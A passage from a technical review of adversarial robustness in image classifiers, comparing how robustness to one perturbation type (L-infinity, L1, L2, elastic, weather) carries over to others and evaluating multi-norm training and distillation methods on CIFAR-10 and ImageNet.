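| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | – | 16.4% |
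| CIFAR-10, L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | – | 53.1% |

Results on MNIST largely match the theorem. L-infinity training gave no protection against L1 attacks, and neither L1 nor L2 training gave any real protection against L-infinity attacks. But robustness carried over between L1 and L2, especially from L2 to L1. Against L1 attacks, the L2-trained network came within about 10 points of the L1-trained network.

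The conflict is milder on CIFAR-10 and very one-sided. The L1-trained network kept three quarters of the L-infinity robustness that training directly against it gives, while the L-infinity network kept only a quarter of the L1 robustness. The theorem doesn't explain this difference because it treats the two attacks alike. Training on both attacks at once raised union accuracy to 61.1%, still below the 66.2% that would be possible if resisting one attack didn't reduce robustness to the other.

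The MNIST results also show that gradient-based attacks can overstate robustness across norms. Under gradient-based L2 attacks, the L-infinity network appeared to keep 78% accuracy, more than the network trained on L2 examples, but an attack that uses only the predicted class cut this to 14.0%. Tramèr and Boneh traced the difference to the first layer, which had learned filters that respond only when a pixel value exceeds a threshold of about 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, and an L-infinity attacker can't raise them past 0.3. An L2 attacker can, but the filter's gradient is zero until the value crosses the threshold, so PGD has no gradient to guide which pixels it raises. This gradient masking appears only under attacks the network didn't train on, so cross-norm tests need at least one attack that doesn't use gradients.

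### Rotations and translations

Shifting an image by three pixels can change thousands of values by large amounts, although a person hardly notices. This exceeds any useful L-infinity, L2 or L1 limit. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh tried every combination on a grid of rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to three pixels. Their network trained on L-infinity perturbations kept about 9% accuracy, hardly more than the 5.9% of an ordinary network. A network trained on rotations and shifts kept more than 82% but had no L-infinity robustness.

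A variant of the theorem covers this pair. The features now lie on a two-dimensional grid, and a small rotation or shift can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions. (Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give $N=49$.) The weak features are interchangeable, so moving them changes nothing. A classifier that looks for the strong feature in one place fails when the attacker moves it. Ignoring all $N$ positions avoids this failure but leaves only the weak features, which L-infinity noise can reverse. The average error over the two attacks is at least $1/2-O(1/\sqrt N)$, so when $N$ is large, no classifier can do much better than $1/2$.

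An attacker can also combine the two, for example with half the permitted rotation and half the permitted noise. Tramèr and Boneh tested such mixtures on networks trained against both kinds of attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one kind per image and 56.0% when it could mix them. On MNIST, it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing L-infinity with L1 on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh had predicted this difference because, for a linear classifier, a mixture of two norm-limited attacks is never stronger than the better of the two, but a mixture of noise and rotation can be. So union accuracy is still optimistic if the attacker can combine different kinds of change.

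### The transfer grid on ImageNet images

CIFAR-10 images are too small for some distortions to look realistic, so Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, used 224-by-224-pixel images from 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each of five perturbation types, they trained a series of ResNet-50 networks, doubling the perturbation size from one network to the next. The norm limits below use pixel values from 0 to 1.

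| Type | What the limit applies to | Sizes | Number of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Largest change to one value | 1/255 to 32/255 | 6 |
| L2 | Euclidean length of the change | 0.59 to 18.8 | 6 |
| L1 | Sum of all changes | 37.5 to 2,400 | 7 |
| JPEG | Largest change to a coefficient of the compressed image | 0.03 to 1 | 6 |
| Elastic | Distance each pixel may move, before smoothing | 0.25 to 16 pixels | 7 |

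The elastic attack sets a displacement for every pixel, smooths the displacements so that neighbouring pixels move together, and resamples the image. Every attack targets one of the 99 wrong classes, chosen at random. Causing a specific mistake is harder than causing any mistake, so the accuracies aren't comparable with AutoAttack scores.

Kang and colleagues ran every attack on every trained network, and the clearest failures were in the networks trained on elastic deformation. These networks were more accurate under elastic attacks than under any other type. Training with deformations of 4 pixels or more generally raised accuracy against elastic attacks in the same range, but lowered it against the other four types. Kang and colleagues doubt that their elastic attack always found the best deformation, but a weak elastic attack couldn't explain the losses under the other types.

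L2 training transferred better to other types of attack than L-infinity training did. It gave slightly lower accuracy under L-infinity attacks but higher accuracy under every other type. This held across nearly the whole range of perturbation sizes, so the result doesn't depend on which L2 size one compares with which L-infinity size.

That last point is why the range of sizes matters. There is no exchange rate between a three-pixel deformation and a change of 8/255, so a comparison at one size of each can give almost any answer. If the elastic attack is too weak, every network survives it and robustness seems to carry over. If it is too strong, every network fails and nothing seems to carry over. Kang and colleagues showed this by deliberately choosing a biased part of their own grid, which made the L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they do in the full results. They propose two rules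 for setting the range:

- At the smallest size, adversarial training should leave accuracy about where ordinary training on clean images does.
- At the largest size, the attack should greatly reduce the accuracy of networks trained against it, or change the image enough to confuse people.

### ImageNet-UA and attacks the designer didn't foresee

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of six attacks that designers aren't supposed to train on: L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor. It leaves out L-infinity and L2 attacks because they are so common that a designer will usually have trained against one of them. The fog and snow attacks optimize the settings of programs that draw weather onto an image, and the Gabor attack does the same with a program that draws striped noise.

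The benchmark deals with the size problem by using six sizes per attack and comparing each accuracy with what direct training can achieve. For an attack $A$ at sizes $\epsilon_1$ to $\epsilon_6$, the score is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)},$$

where Acc is the network's accuracy and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training against $A$ itself reaches at that size. For the elastic attack, the six ATA values fall from 85.9% to 22.5% and average 67%. A network that averages 33.5% over the same sizes scores 50, so it is half as robust as networks trained for that attack. The mean over the six unforeseen attacks is called mUAR.

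| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | L2 score | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
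| L2, 18.8 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Up to 4/255, stronger L-infinity training improves robustness to all the attacks tested. Beyond 8/255 it helps only against L-infinity attacks, and at 32/255 mUAR has fallen by a quarter and the L2 score by over 40%. Testing only with L-infinity attacks would favor the network trained at 16/255, although the one trained at 4/255 is more robust to the unforeseen attacks and more accurate on clean images.

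L2 training again does better than L-infinity training. The L-infinity network at 4/255 and the L2 network at 4.7 have almost the same L-infinity score, but the L2 network's mUAR is 4.5 points higher and its clean accuracy is 1.6 points lower. L2 training improved the score for every attack except fog, including elastic, snow and Gabor attacks, which look nothing like L2 noise. Training on L-infinity and L2 together raised mUAR only slightly further, to 50.9.

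Kang and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that current defences provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks. Even the worst adversarially trained network in the table scores more than twice as high as the ordinary one, but the best still has only about half the robustness that training directly against each attack would give.

These figures come from an earlier version of the benchmark, which had eight attacks. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues revised the paper in 2023, and the benchmark now has 18 new attacks. *Position* (2024) notes that the revised paper evaluates networks with only eight of them, at three strengths, to keep testing on ImageNet manageable. A high score therefore measures robustness to only a limited selection of possible attacks.

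### When robustness does carry over

Training on random distortions can also help against attacks. AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of an image and uses no adversarial examples. In the ImageNet-UA tests, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix scored an mUAR of 23.2, compared with 13.2 for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, tested whether adversarial training helps against natural distortions, and vice versa, on five datasets including CIFAR-10. The six random distortions were elastic deformation, occlusion, waves, Gaussian noise, blur and saturation changes. For a fair comparison, they set the strengths of these distortions and of a ten-step L-infinity attack so that each lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 10 points. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on naturally distorted images.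 Training on elastic, occluded or wavy images improved accuracy on the matching distortions and under the adversarial attack, without lowering clean accuracy.

Kang and colleagues found instead that elastic training hurt, but they used the worst deformations an optimizer could find, whereas Gulshad and colleagues used random ones. Gulshad and colleagues also tested against a very mild adversarial attack. It lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 10 points, whereas the standard CIFAR-10 attack at 8/255 reduces it to zero. The robustness carried over from natural distortions could easily vanish at that strength.

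A general theory of when robustness carries over is still mostly missing, as *Position* also notes. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, offer a partial one. They divide a network into a feature extractor $h$ and a classifier on top of it, and measure how much the features can vary within a threat model $N$:

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb E_x\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2.$$

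If a model is trained against the threat model $S$ and the attacker uses a larger one, $T$, that contains $S$, the expected loss rises by at most $\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$, where $\rho$ and $\sigma$ limit how quickly the loss and the top classifier can change.

By itself, this bound shows little more than that stable features make a stable network, and a designer who doesn't know $T$ can't compute it. To make it useful, we need to relate $V(h,T)$ to $V(h,S)$, which training can reduce. That relation can be loose, as the linear score from earlier shows. If we ignore the range of pixel values, the score can vary up to 16 times as much within the L2 limit of 0.5 as within the L-infinity limit of 8/255. A score with a single weight reaches that factor, while a score that depends equally on all 3,072 values varies less under L2 than under L-infinity. Lowering $V(h,S)$ during training restricts what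 other attacks can do, but it may not restrict them enough.

Dai and colleagues tested the idea by adding a penalty on $V(h,S)$ to adversarial training, which improved robustness to unforeseen attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small subset of ImageNet. This suggests that some of the failure to carry over comes from the training objective rather than from an unavoidable conflict between features.

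### L1 attacks on L-infinity networks in 2026

Most public comparisons still use one norm at a time. Of the four RobustBench tracks that Bunzel compared in July 2026, three use L-infinity limits and one uses an L2 limit. Networks have improved a great deal since 2019, so the old accuracies are mainly of historical interest, but recent work on L1 attacks supports the geometric explanation.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limit an L1 attack in two ways at once:

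$$\|\delta\|_1\le B,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le c.$$

The budget $B$ stays fixed at 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, while the cap $c$ on each value falls from 1, which is no restriction, to 2/255. Geometrically, the cap cuts off the tips of the octahedron. The attack must apply the cap during its search, because clipping a finished perturbation leaves part of the budget unused. In one test, clipping afterward reduced the attack's success by 88 points.

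Ordinary networks are vulnerable even when an attack can't change any single value by much. In all 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary network, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success under some per-value cap of 32/255 or lower. Shirian and colleagues also attacked two networks trained on L-infinity examples, both versions of a transformer called XCiT, using the L1 version of AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attack fell below 95% of its original success under every cap they tried, including 64/255. L-infinity training had apparently made small changes to many values less useful to the attacker, so more of the attack's success depended on large changes to a few.

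L-infinity training still gave some protection against L1 attacks here. Without a cap, the attack succeeded on 20.79% of the ImageNet images that XCiT had classified correctly, compared with 89.03% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 63.50% for an ordinary vision transformer. The architectures differ, so training may not explain the whole gap. The L1 budget was also small. The smallest budget Kang and colleagues used was 37.5, nearly twice as large, and even at that size adversarial training against L1 kept accuracy within about 2 points of an ordinary network's clean accuracy. The L-infinity network would presumably do much worse at larger budgets.

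The measured weakness also depends on the attack. SLIDE, Tramèr and Boneh's 2019 L1 attack, succeeded on only 6.02% of the same ImageNet images, compared with 20.79% for the newer attack. Each attack had a single run of 100 steps, so the higher figure is still a lower bound on the share of vulnerable images. Tramèr and Boneh tested more strictly on CIFAR-10, running SLIDE with 20 restarts and adding two other L1 attacks, but their L1 accuracies may still be too high.

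## Training and distilling for several kinds of perturbation

Adversarial training can include several kinds of perturbation at once, and on CIFAR-10 this reduces a small network's accuracy less than the conflict between norms might suggest. With the best method tested in *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024), a ResNet-18 variant classified 44.6% of images correctly under all three of L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks. A ResNet-18 trained on L-infinity attacks alone classified 47.4% correctly under L-infinity attacks. Researchers have barely tried adding distillation. Some students of an L-infinity teacher resist unseen attacks much better than others, but the best one only reaches about the level of ordinary adversarial training. There seem to be no published results for students whose teachers are robust to different norms.

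### Average loss and worst-case loss

The usual CIFAR-10 limits for this problem are 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. Tramèr and Boneh proposed the two simplest training objectives. Both attack every training image once in each norm. AVG minimizes the average of the resulting losses, and MAX minimizes only the largest:

$$\text{AVG: }\ \frac13\sum_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon_p}\mathrm{CE}\big(y,s(x+\delta)\big),\qquad \text{MAX: }\ \max_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon_p}\mathrm{CE}\big(y,s(x+\delta)\big).$$

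Suppose the attacks on an image produce losses of 0.5 for L-infinity, 0.4 for L2 and 1.2 for L1. AVG trains on the mean loss, 0.7, so all three attacked images affect the weight update, while MAX trains on the largest, 1.2, so only the L1 image does. MAX is closer to union accuracy, which counts an image as wrong if any one of the attacks succeeds.

Maini and colleagues moved the choice between norms into the attack itself. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), appears in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019). At every attack step, it tries the steepest move for each norm, projects the result back into that norm's limit, and keeps whichever candidate has the highest loss:

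$$\delta_p=\Pi_p\big(\delta^t+v_p\big),\qquad \delta^{t+1}=\arg\max_{\delta\in\{\delta_1,\delta_2,\delta_\infty\}}\mathrm{CE}\big(y,s(x+\delta)\big).$$

The L-infinity move $v_\infty$ changes every pixel value by the same amount, the L2 move follows the gradient, and the L1 move changes only the few values with the largest gradients. MSD can switch norms during an attack, while MAX finishes three separate attacks before comparing them.

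These methods are slow because they compute attacks in three norms. A faster method, SAT, picks one norm at random each time, so it takes about as long as training on a single norm. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 variant, averaged over five training runs. E-AT and RAMP are explained below.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT (random norm) | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
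| AVG | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| MAX | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 82.2% | 42.7% | 67.5% | 53.6% | 42.4% |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

In every row, union accuracy is within two points of L-infinity accuracy, so a network that classifies an image correctly under the L-infinity attack nearly always does so under the other two. A method's union accuracy therefore depends mainly on how much L-infinity robustness it keeps. AVG and SAT fall almost seven points below the L-infinity network's 47.4%, MSD falls 2.5 points below it, and MAX 1.7.

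In exchange, MAX has lower clean, L2 and L1 accuracy than AVG. Its L2 accuracy is only slightly lower, even compared with that of a network trained on L2 attacks alone. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports 68.8% for such a network of the same type, under the more lenient PGD-20 attack. AVG nearly matches that figure, and MAX is within three points of it. MSD's finer search has no visible benefit here, since its union accuracy is practically the same as MAX's.

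### Fine-tuning from one norm to another

Training on several norms can start from a network that is already robust in one. Croce and Hein briefly fine-tune such a network on attacks in other norms. Their method, E-AT, randomly picks either an L-infinity or an L1 attack for each step and leaves out L2.

A linear classifier shows why this can work. If it classifies two attacked versions of an image correctly, it also classifies every mixture of them correctly. Resisting L1 attacks up to $\epsilon_1$ and L-infinity attacks up to $\epsilon_\infty$ therefore protects it against everything in the convex hull of the two shapes. Ignoring the range of pixel values, the hull contains every L2 change of length up to

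$$\sqrt{\epsilon_1\,\epsilon_\infty}=\sqrt{12\times 8/255}\approx 0.61,$$

which is more than the usual L2 limit of 0.5. Deep networks aren't linear, but E-AT still reaches 67.5% under L2 attacks, within a point of AVG, which does train on them. At an L2 limit of 1.5, far outside the hull, leaving out L2 is costly. E-AT then scores only 25.5% under L2 attacks when trained from scratch, compared with 35.7% for MAX.

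Fine-tuning a network on one kind of perturbation can quickly reduce its robustness to another. Jiang and Singh took a network trained for L-infinity robustness and fine-tuned it on L1 adversarial examples. After a single epoch, it had lost much of its L-infinity robustness, even on its training images. E-AT reduced the drop but didn't prevent it.

### RAMP and its resemblance to distillation

RAMP tries to preserve the original robustness with a loss that works much like distillation. In a fine-tuning step for an L-infinity network, it does the following:

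1. Attack each image in the batch with an L-infinity attack and, separately, with an L1 attack. Call the student's predictions $s(x+\delta_\infty)$ and $s(x+\delta_1)$.
2. Select the images that the network still classifies correctly under the L-infinity attack.
3. On those images, penalize $\mathrm{KL}\big(s(x+\delta_\infty)\,\|\,s(x+\delta_1)\big)$, which pulls the L1 prediction towards the L-infinity one.
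4. On all images, add the cross-entropy of whichever attacked version has the higher loss, and update the weights on the sum.

The prediction under one attack thus serves as a soft label for the other, as the clean prediction does in TRADES. Suppose the network gives an image of a cat probabilities of 0.60 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.05 for truck under the L-infinity attack, and 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 under the L1 attack. The L1 version has the higher cross-entropy, so it also gets the hard label. With a weight of 2 on the divergence and the L-infinity prediction held constant, the combined loss has the same gradient as 3 times the cross-entropy with a single label of 0.73, 0.23 and 0.03. Wrong predictions are never used as targets, so if the L-infinity attack had also fooled the network, only the hard label would remain.

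The network acts as its own teacher here, so it can't supply knowledge it doesn't already have, as a separate teacher could. When training from scratch, RAMP also trains two copies of the network in each epoch, both from the same weights, one on clean images and the other on attacked ones. In each layer, it keeps the clean update only if it points in broadly the same direction as the adversarial update. It then scales the clean update by the cosine of the angle between them and averages the two. Jiang and Singh call this gradient projection. Added on its own to L-infinity training, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3%.

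RAMP's resemblance to distillation matters less because its soft labels don't clearly help. When models are trained from scratch, RAMP's 0.6-point lead over MAX is about the same as the standard deviation between runs, and gradient projection could account for all of it. Fine-tuning gives a cleaner comparison because RAMP then uses the soft labels without gradient projection. At the two other sets of perturbation limits that Jiang and Singh tried, fine-tuned RAMP beat fine-tuned MAX by 0.1 and 0.3 points. Most of RAMP's advantage over E-AT therefore seems to come from the worst-case loss, which MAX also uses.

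RAMP takes less time than MAX. With a lower weight on the divergence, it also matches MAX's union accuracy of 44.0%, and its clean accuracy is 1.7 points higher.

### Union accuracy at other limits

Jin and colleagues designed S2O (March 2026) as an addition to adversarial training and also combined it with RAMP. They treat the network's weights as random variables and derive a bound on robust test error that depends partly on how strongly the weights are correlated. S2O estimates this correlation from the activations entering the last layer, on both clean and attacked images, and penalizes it in the loss. In single-norm training, this lengthens an epoch by about 20%.

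The table gives union accuracy for the ResNet-18 variant at two sets of limits, each with an L1 limit of 12.

| Training | L-infinity 2/255, L2 0.5 | L-infinity 8/255, L2 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| E-AT, from scratch | 55.4% | 25.5% |
| MAX, from scratch | 56.4% | 35.6% |
| RAMP, from scratch | 59.1% | 37.1% |
| RAMP with S2O, from scratch | 59.9% | 37.5% |
| E-AT, fine-tuned | 57.9% | 31.5% |
| MAX, fine-tuned | 60.0% | 36.6% |
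| RAMP, fine-tuned | 60.1% | 36.9% |

Jin and colleagues describe their results as state of the art at both sets of limits. At the smaller L-infinity limit, this is true only for networks trained from scratch, because fine-tuned MAX and RAMP had already scored slightly higher in 2024. At the other limits, S2O has the best score, but it leads RAMP by only 0.4 points, and Jin and colleagues don't report the spread across runs. They also don't report a union score at the usual limits, so S2O's 59.9% can't be compared with RAMP's 44.6%.

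Scores are higher at the smaller L-infinity limit because the test is easier. The corners of a cube with a limit of 2/255 lie about 0.43 from its centre, inside the L2 ball of radius 0.5. Every permitted L-infinity change is therefore also a permitted L2 change, so the attacker effectively has only two norms to choose from.

Larger networks reach higher union accuracy but lose more L-infinity robustness. Jiang and Singh fine-tuned a WideResNet-70-16 that had trained with extra data, and it reached 53.3% at the usual limits, compared with 51.6% for E-AT. Its L-infinity accuracy was 54.7%. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, list what appears to be the same network before fine-tuning at 66.0%, so resisting the other two norms cost about 11 points. A WideResNet-28-10 with extra data lost about four points, from 59.8% to 55.9%. (That second result deserves some caution. Jiang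 and Singh report almost identical scores in every column for two different WideResNet-28-10 networks after RAMP, although E-AT left the same two networks 2.6 points apart.)

On ImageNet, robustness is weakest against L1 attacks. With perturbation limits of 4/255 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 255 for L1, a small XCiT transformer reached a union accuracy of 29.1% with RAMP, compared with 23.4% with E-AT. RAMP's accuracy was 6.2 points higher under L1 attacks, but 2.4 points lower both under L-infinity attacks and on clean images.

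### OODRobustBench and attacks outside the training norms

Union accuracy still covers only attacks that the designer chose to train on or measure. OODRobustBench tests networks on changes they weren't trained for, either by keeping the training attack and changing the images or by keeping the images and changing the attack. For changed images, Li and colleagues use four alternative datasets and 15 kinds of corruption at five severities. They replace AutoAttack with MM5, a set of attacks that gives similar results about 32 times faster.

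For networks trained against L-infinity changes of 8/255, OODRobustBench uses six unseen attacks:

| Attack | What it changes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Every value, by more than in training | 12/255 |
| L2 | Values, within a Euclidean distance | 0.5 |
| PPGD and LPA | The image, within a learned measure of how different it looks to people | 0.5 each |
| ReColor | Colours | 0.06 |
| StAdv | Positions of pixels | 0.05 |

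The score is the mean accuracy over the six attacks. It can be much higher than union accuracy, because an image that the model misclassifies under only one attack still counts as correct for the other five.

Li and colleagues analysed 706 robust networks, most of which they had trained themselves. CIFAR-10 networks trained on L-infinity attacks were on average 18 points less accurate under unseen attacks than under the training attack. A linear fit on robustness to the training attack explained more than 70% of the variance in robustness to L2 attacks and to larger L-infinity attacks. Robustness to the training attack also predicted robustness to ReColor, but it explained almost none of the variance in robustness to LPA and StAdv.

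Improving robustness to the training attack therefore improves robustness to unseen attacks by a smaller amount. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the study scored 70.7% under the training attack and 35.8% under the unseen ones. A ResNet-18 variant that Wong and colleagues trained with their fast FGSM method scored 43.3% and 24.8%, so the gap between the two networks was 27 points under the training attack and 11 points under the unseen ones. Extending the fitted line to 100% robustness under the training attack gives only 52% under the unseen ones. This extrapolates far beyond existing networks and is weak evidence about new kinds of training.

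Some methods depart from the trend. A WideResNet-34-20 trained with hypersphere embedding, which normalizes the network's last features and weights, scored 53.8% under the training attack and 46.2% under the unseen ones. A TRADES WideResNet-34-10 with about the same robustness to the training attack scored 26.5% under the unseen ones. The gap of almost 20 points is large enough that it would be worth running attacks designed for the normalized output before relying on the result.

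Training on several attacks helped less than one might expect. Li and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks trained on L-infinity, L2, StAdv and ReColor attacks together, so most of the six test attacks were not really unseen. Across those six, the network trained with the average loss scored 30.5% and the one trained with the worst-case loss scored 30.0%, compared with 27.9% for an undistilled ResNet-18 trained only on L-infinity attacks. Under the original L-infinity attack, the average-loss network scored 39.9% and the worst-case network 25.6%, while the ResNet-18 scored 49.4%. The worst-case loss had protected L-infinity robustness best when the training attacks were L-infinity, L2 and L1, but it protected it much worse here. A plausible reason is that one of the added attacks usually had the highest loss, so training rarely used the L-infinity attack.

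Jiang and Singh had more success with a different set of unseen attacks: fog, snow, Gabor noise, elastic deformation, JPEG changes and L0 attacks. On WideResNet-28-10 networks, union accuracy over all six attacks was 19.1% after L-infinity training, 24.4% with MAX and 26.1% with RAMP. Average accuracy rose less, from 46.2% with L-infinity training to 50.9% with RAMP, and about four fifths of that increase came from the JPEG attack. RAMP did no better than L-infinity training on L0 attacks and slightly worse on fog and Gabor noise.

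### Distilled students on unseen attacks

Lee and Chung ran OODRobustBench on ResNet-18 students distilled from the overconfident WideResNet-28-10 teacher that scores 63.38% under AutoAttack. All the students trained only on L-infinity attacks. The last two rows of the table show undistilled networks from Li and colleagues' study, whose seen robustness was measured with MM5 instead of AutoAttack.

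| Training | L-infinity, 8/255 | Six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.79% | 18.25% |
| RSLAD | 40.57% | 20.77% |
| AdaAD | 43.27% | 20.62% |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 44.76% | 24.83% |
| SAAD-C | 49.72% | 26.06% |
| SAAD | 50.35% | 27.19% |
| No teacher, fast FGSM training | 43.3% | 24.8% |
| No teacher, PGD training | 49.4% | 27.9% |

SAAD, which gives more weight to images on which the teacher is uncertain, is 9.6 points more accurate than ARD under AutoAttack and 8.9 points more accurate on the unseen attacks, so nearly the whole gain carries over. The gain on unseen attacks probably isn't confined to the two that use ordinary norms, because each of those would then have had to gain about 27 points. Robustness on attacked images from shifted datasets rises by a similar amount, from 25.87% to 35.36%.

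Even so, the SAAD student misclassifies almost three quarters of images under an average unseen attack. Lee and Chung also included no student trained without distillation, so we can't tell from their comparison what the teacher adds. As a rough substitute, Li and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 has about the same seen robustness as the SAAD student and scores 0.7 points higher on the unseen attacks. The ARD student, by contrast, does much worse on unseen attacks than the fast FGSM network, which is only 2.5 points more robust to the training attack. The 8.9-point gain thus seems to restore robustness that the ARD student lost because its teacher was badly matched. Some of the gain may also come from SAAD's weight averaging, which the other students lacked.

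This comparison is imperfect because the two papers use different training recipes and don't seem to average their dataset-shift results in the same way. Lee and Chung report about 74% clean accuracy on shifted images for networks that score 84% on ordinary ones, while Li and colleagues report 65% for a network with nearly the same ordinary accuracy. If the unseen-attack scores have a similar problem, the comparison is off by an unknown amount. Testing Lee and Chung's own PGD-AT and TRADES networks on the same six attacks would settle this with little extra computation.

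RSLAD and ARD are within 0.2 points of each other in robustness under AutoAttack, but RSLAD is 2.5 points better on the unseen attacks. RSLAD's soft-label attack may explain the difference, but a single comparison with one teacher isn't enough to show that.

### Teachers that differ in attack or algorithm

If each norm favours different features, a student could in principle learn from a separate teacher for each norm. The closest existing method is in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (Ullah, Zaidi and Munir, 2025). It trains copies of one network on four attacks (FGSM, two of its variants, and PGD) and uses them as teachers for a student trained only on clean images. For each image, the method gives more weight to teachers whose logits have a higher cosine similarity to the student's.

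Ullah and colleagues report better robustness to various attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. But in their usual form, all four training attacks search the same L-infinity cube, so the teachers learn to resist the same set of changes even though they were attacked in different ways. Weighting teachers by their similarity to the student is meant to favour the most accurate ones, but it favours those that agree with the student, even when the student is wrong. And since the student never trains on attacked images, it has to get its robustness from the teachers, a kind of transfer that failed with several of Goldblum and colleagues' larger teachers.

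In *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers* (2024), clean and robust accuracy both improved with more teachers, with teachers of different architectures, and with teachers trained by different adversarial training algorithms. This suggests that diverse teachers help, but the paper doesn't test teachers trained against different perturbation norms.

### The missing experiment

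A direct test would train three teachers of the same architecture, one each for L-infinity, L2 and L1, and distil them into a ResNet-18 with a loss such as

$$\frac13\sum_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}}\mathrm{KL}\big(t_p(x)\,\|\,s(x+\delta_p)\big),$$

where $t_p$ is the teacher for norm $p$ and $\delta_p$ attacks the student in that norm. This is RSLAD's adversarial term with a different teacher for each attack. Every teacher labels the clean image, because an L-infinity teacher shown an L1-attacked image would often give the wrong answer. A worst-case version would keep only the largest of the three divergences, as MAX does.

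A simpler experiment needs only one teacher that already resists attacks in all three norms, such as the WideResNet-70-16 with 53.3% union accuracy. Four students, trained on either L-infinity attacks or all three norms, each with and without the teacher, would separate the effect of the training attacks from that of the teacher. A fifth student, trained on all three norms with uniformly smoothed labels, would show whether any gain requires a teacher. All five should use the same architecture, data and early stopping. The evaluation should report union accuracy under AutoAttack and, separately, accuracy on the six unseen attacks.

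Distillation should improve union accuracy, because union accuracy at the usual perturbation limits mostly follows L-infinity accuracy, which a well-matched L-infinity teacher raised by about four points over TRADES. But an attacker who can choose among three norms defeats the student on at least as many images as an attacker limited to one. There would then be more training images that a small student can't learn to classify robustly, and confident labels on such images cause overfitting in ordinary adversarial distillation. To avoid this, the teachers would need to be uncertain about images that are hard under even one of the norms.

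RAMP's union accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across five runs. With five runs per method and similar variation, a gain of less than about 0.8 points could easily be chance.
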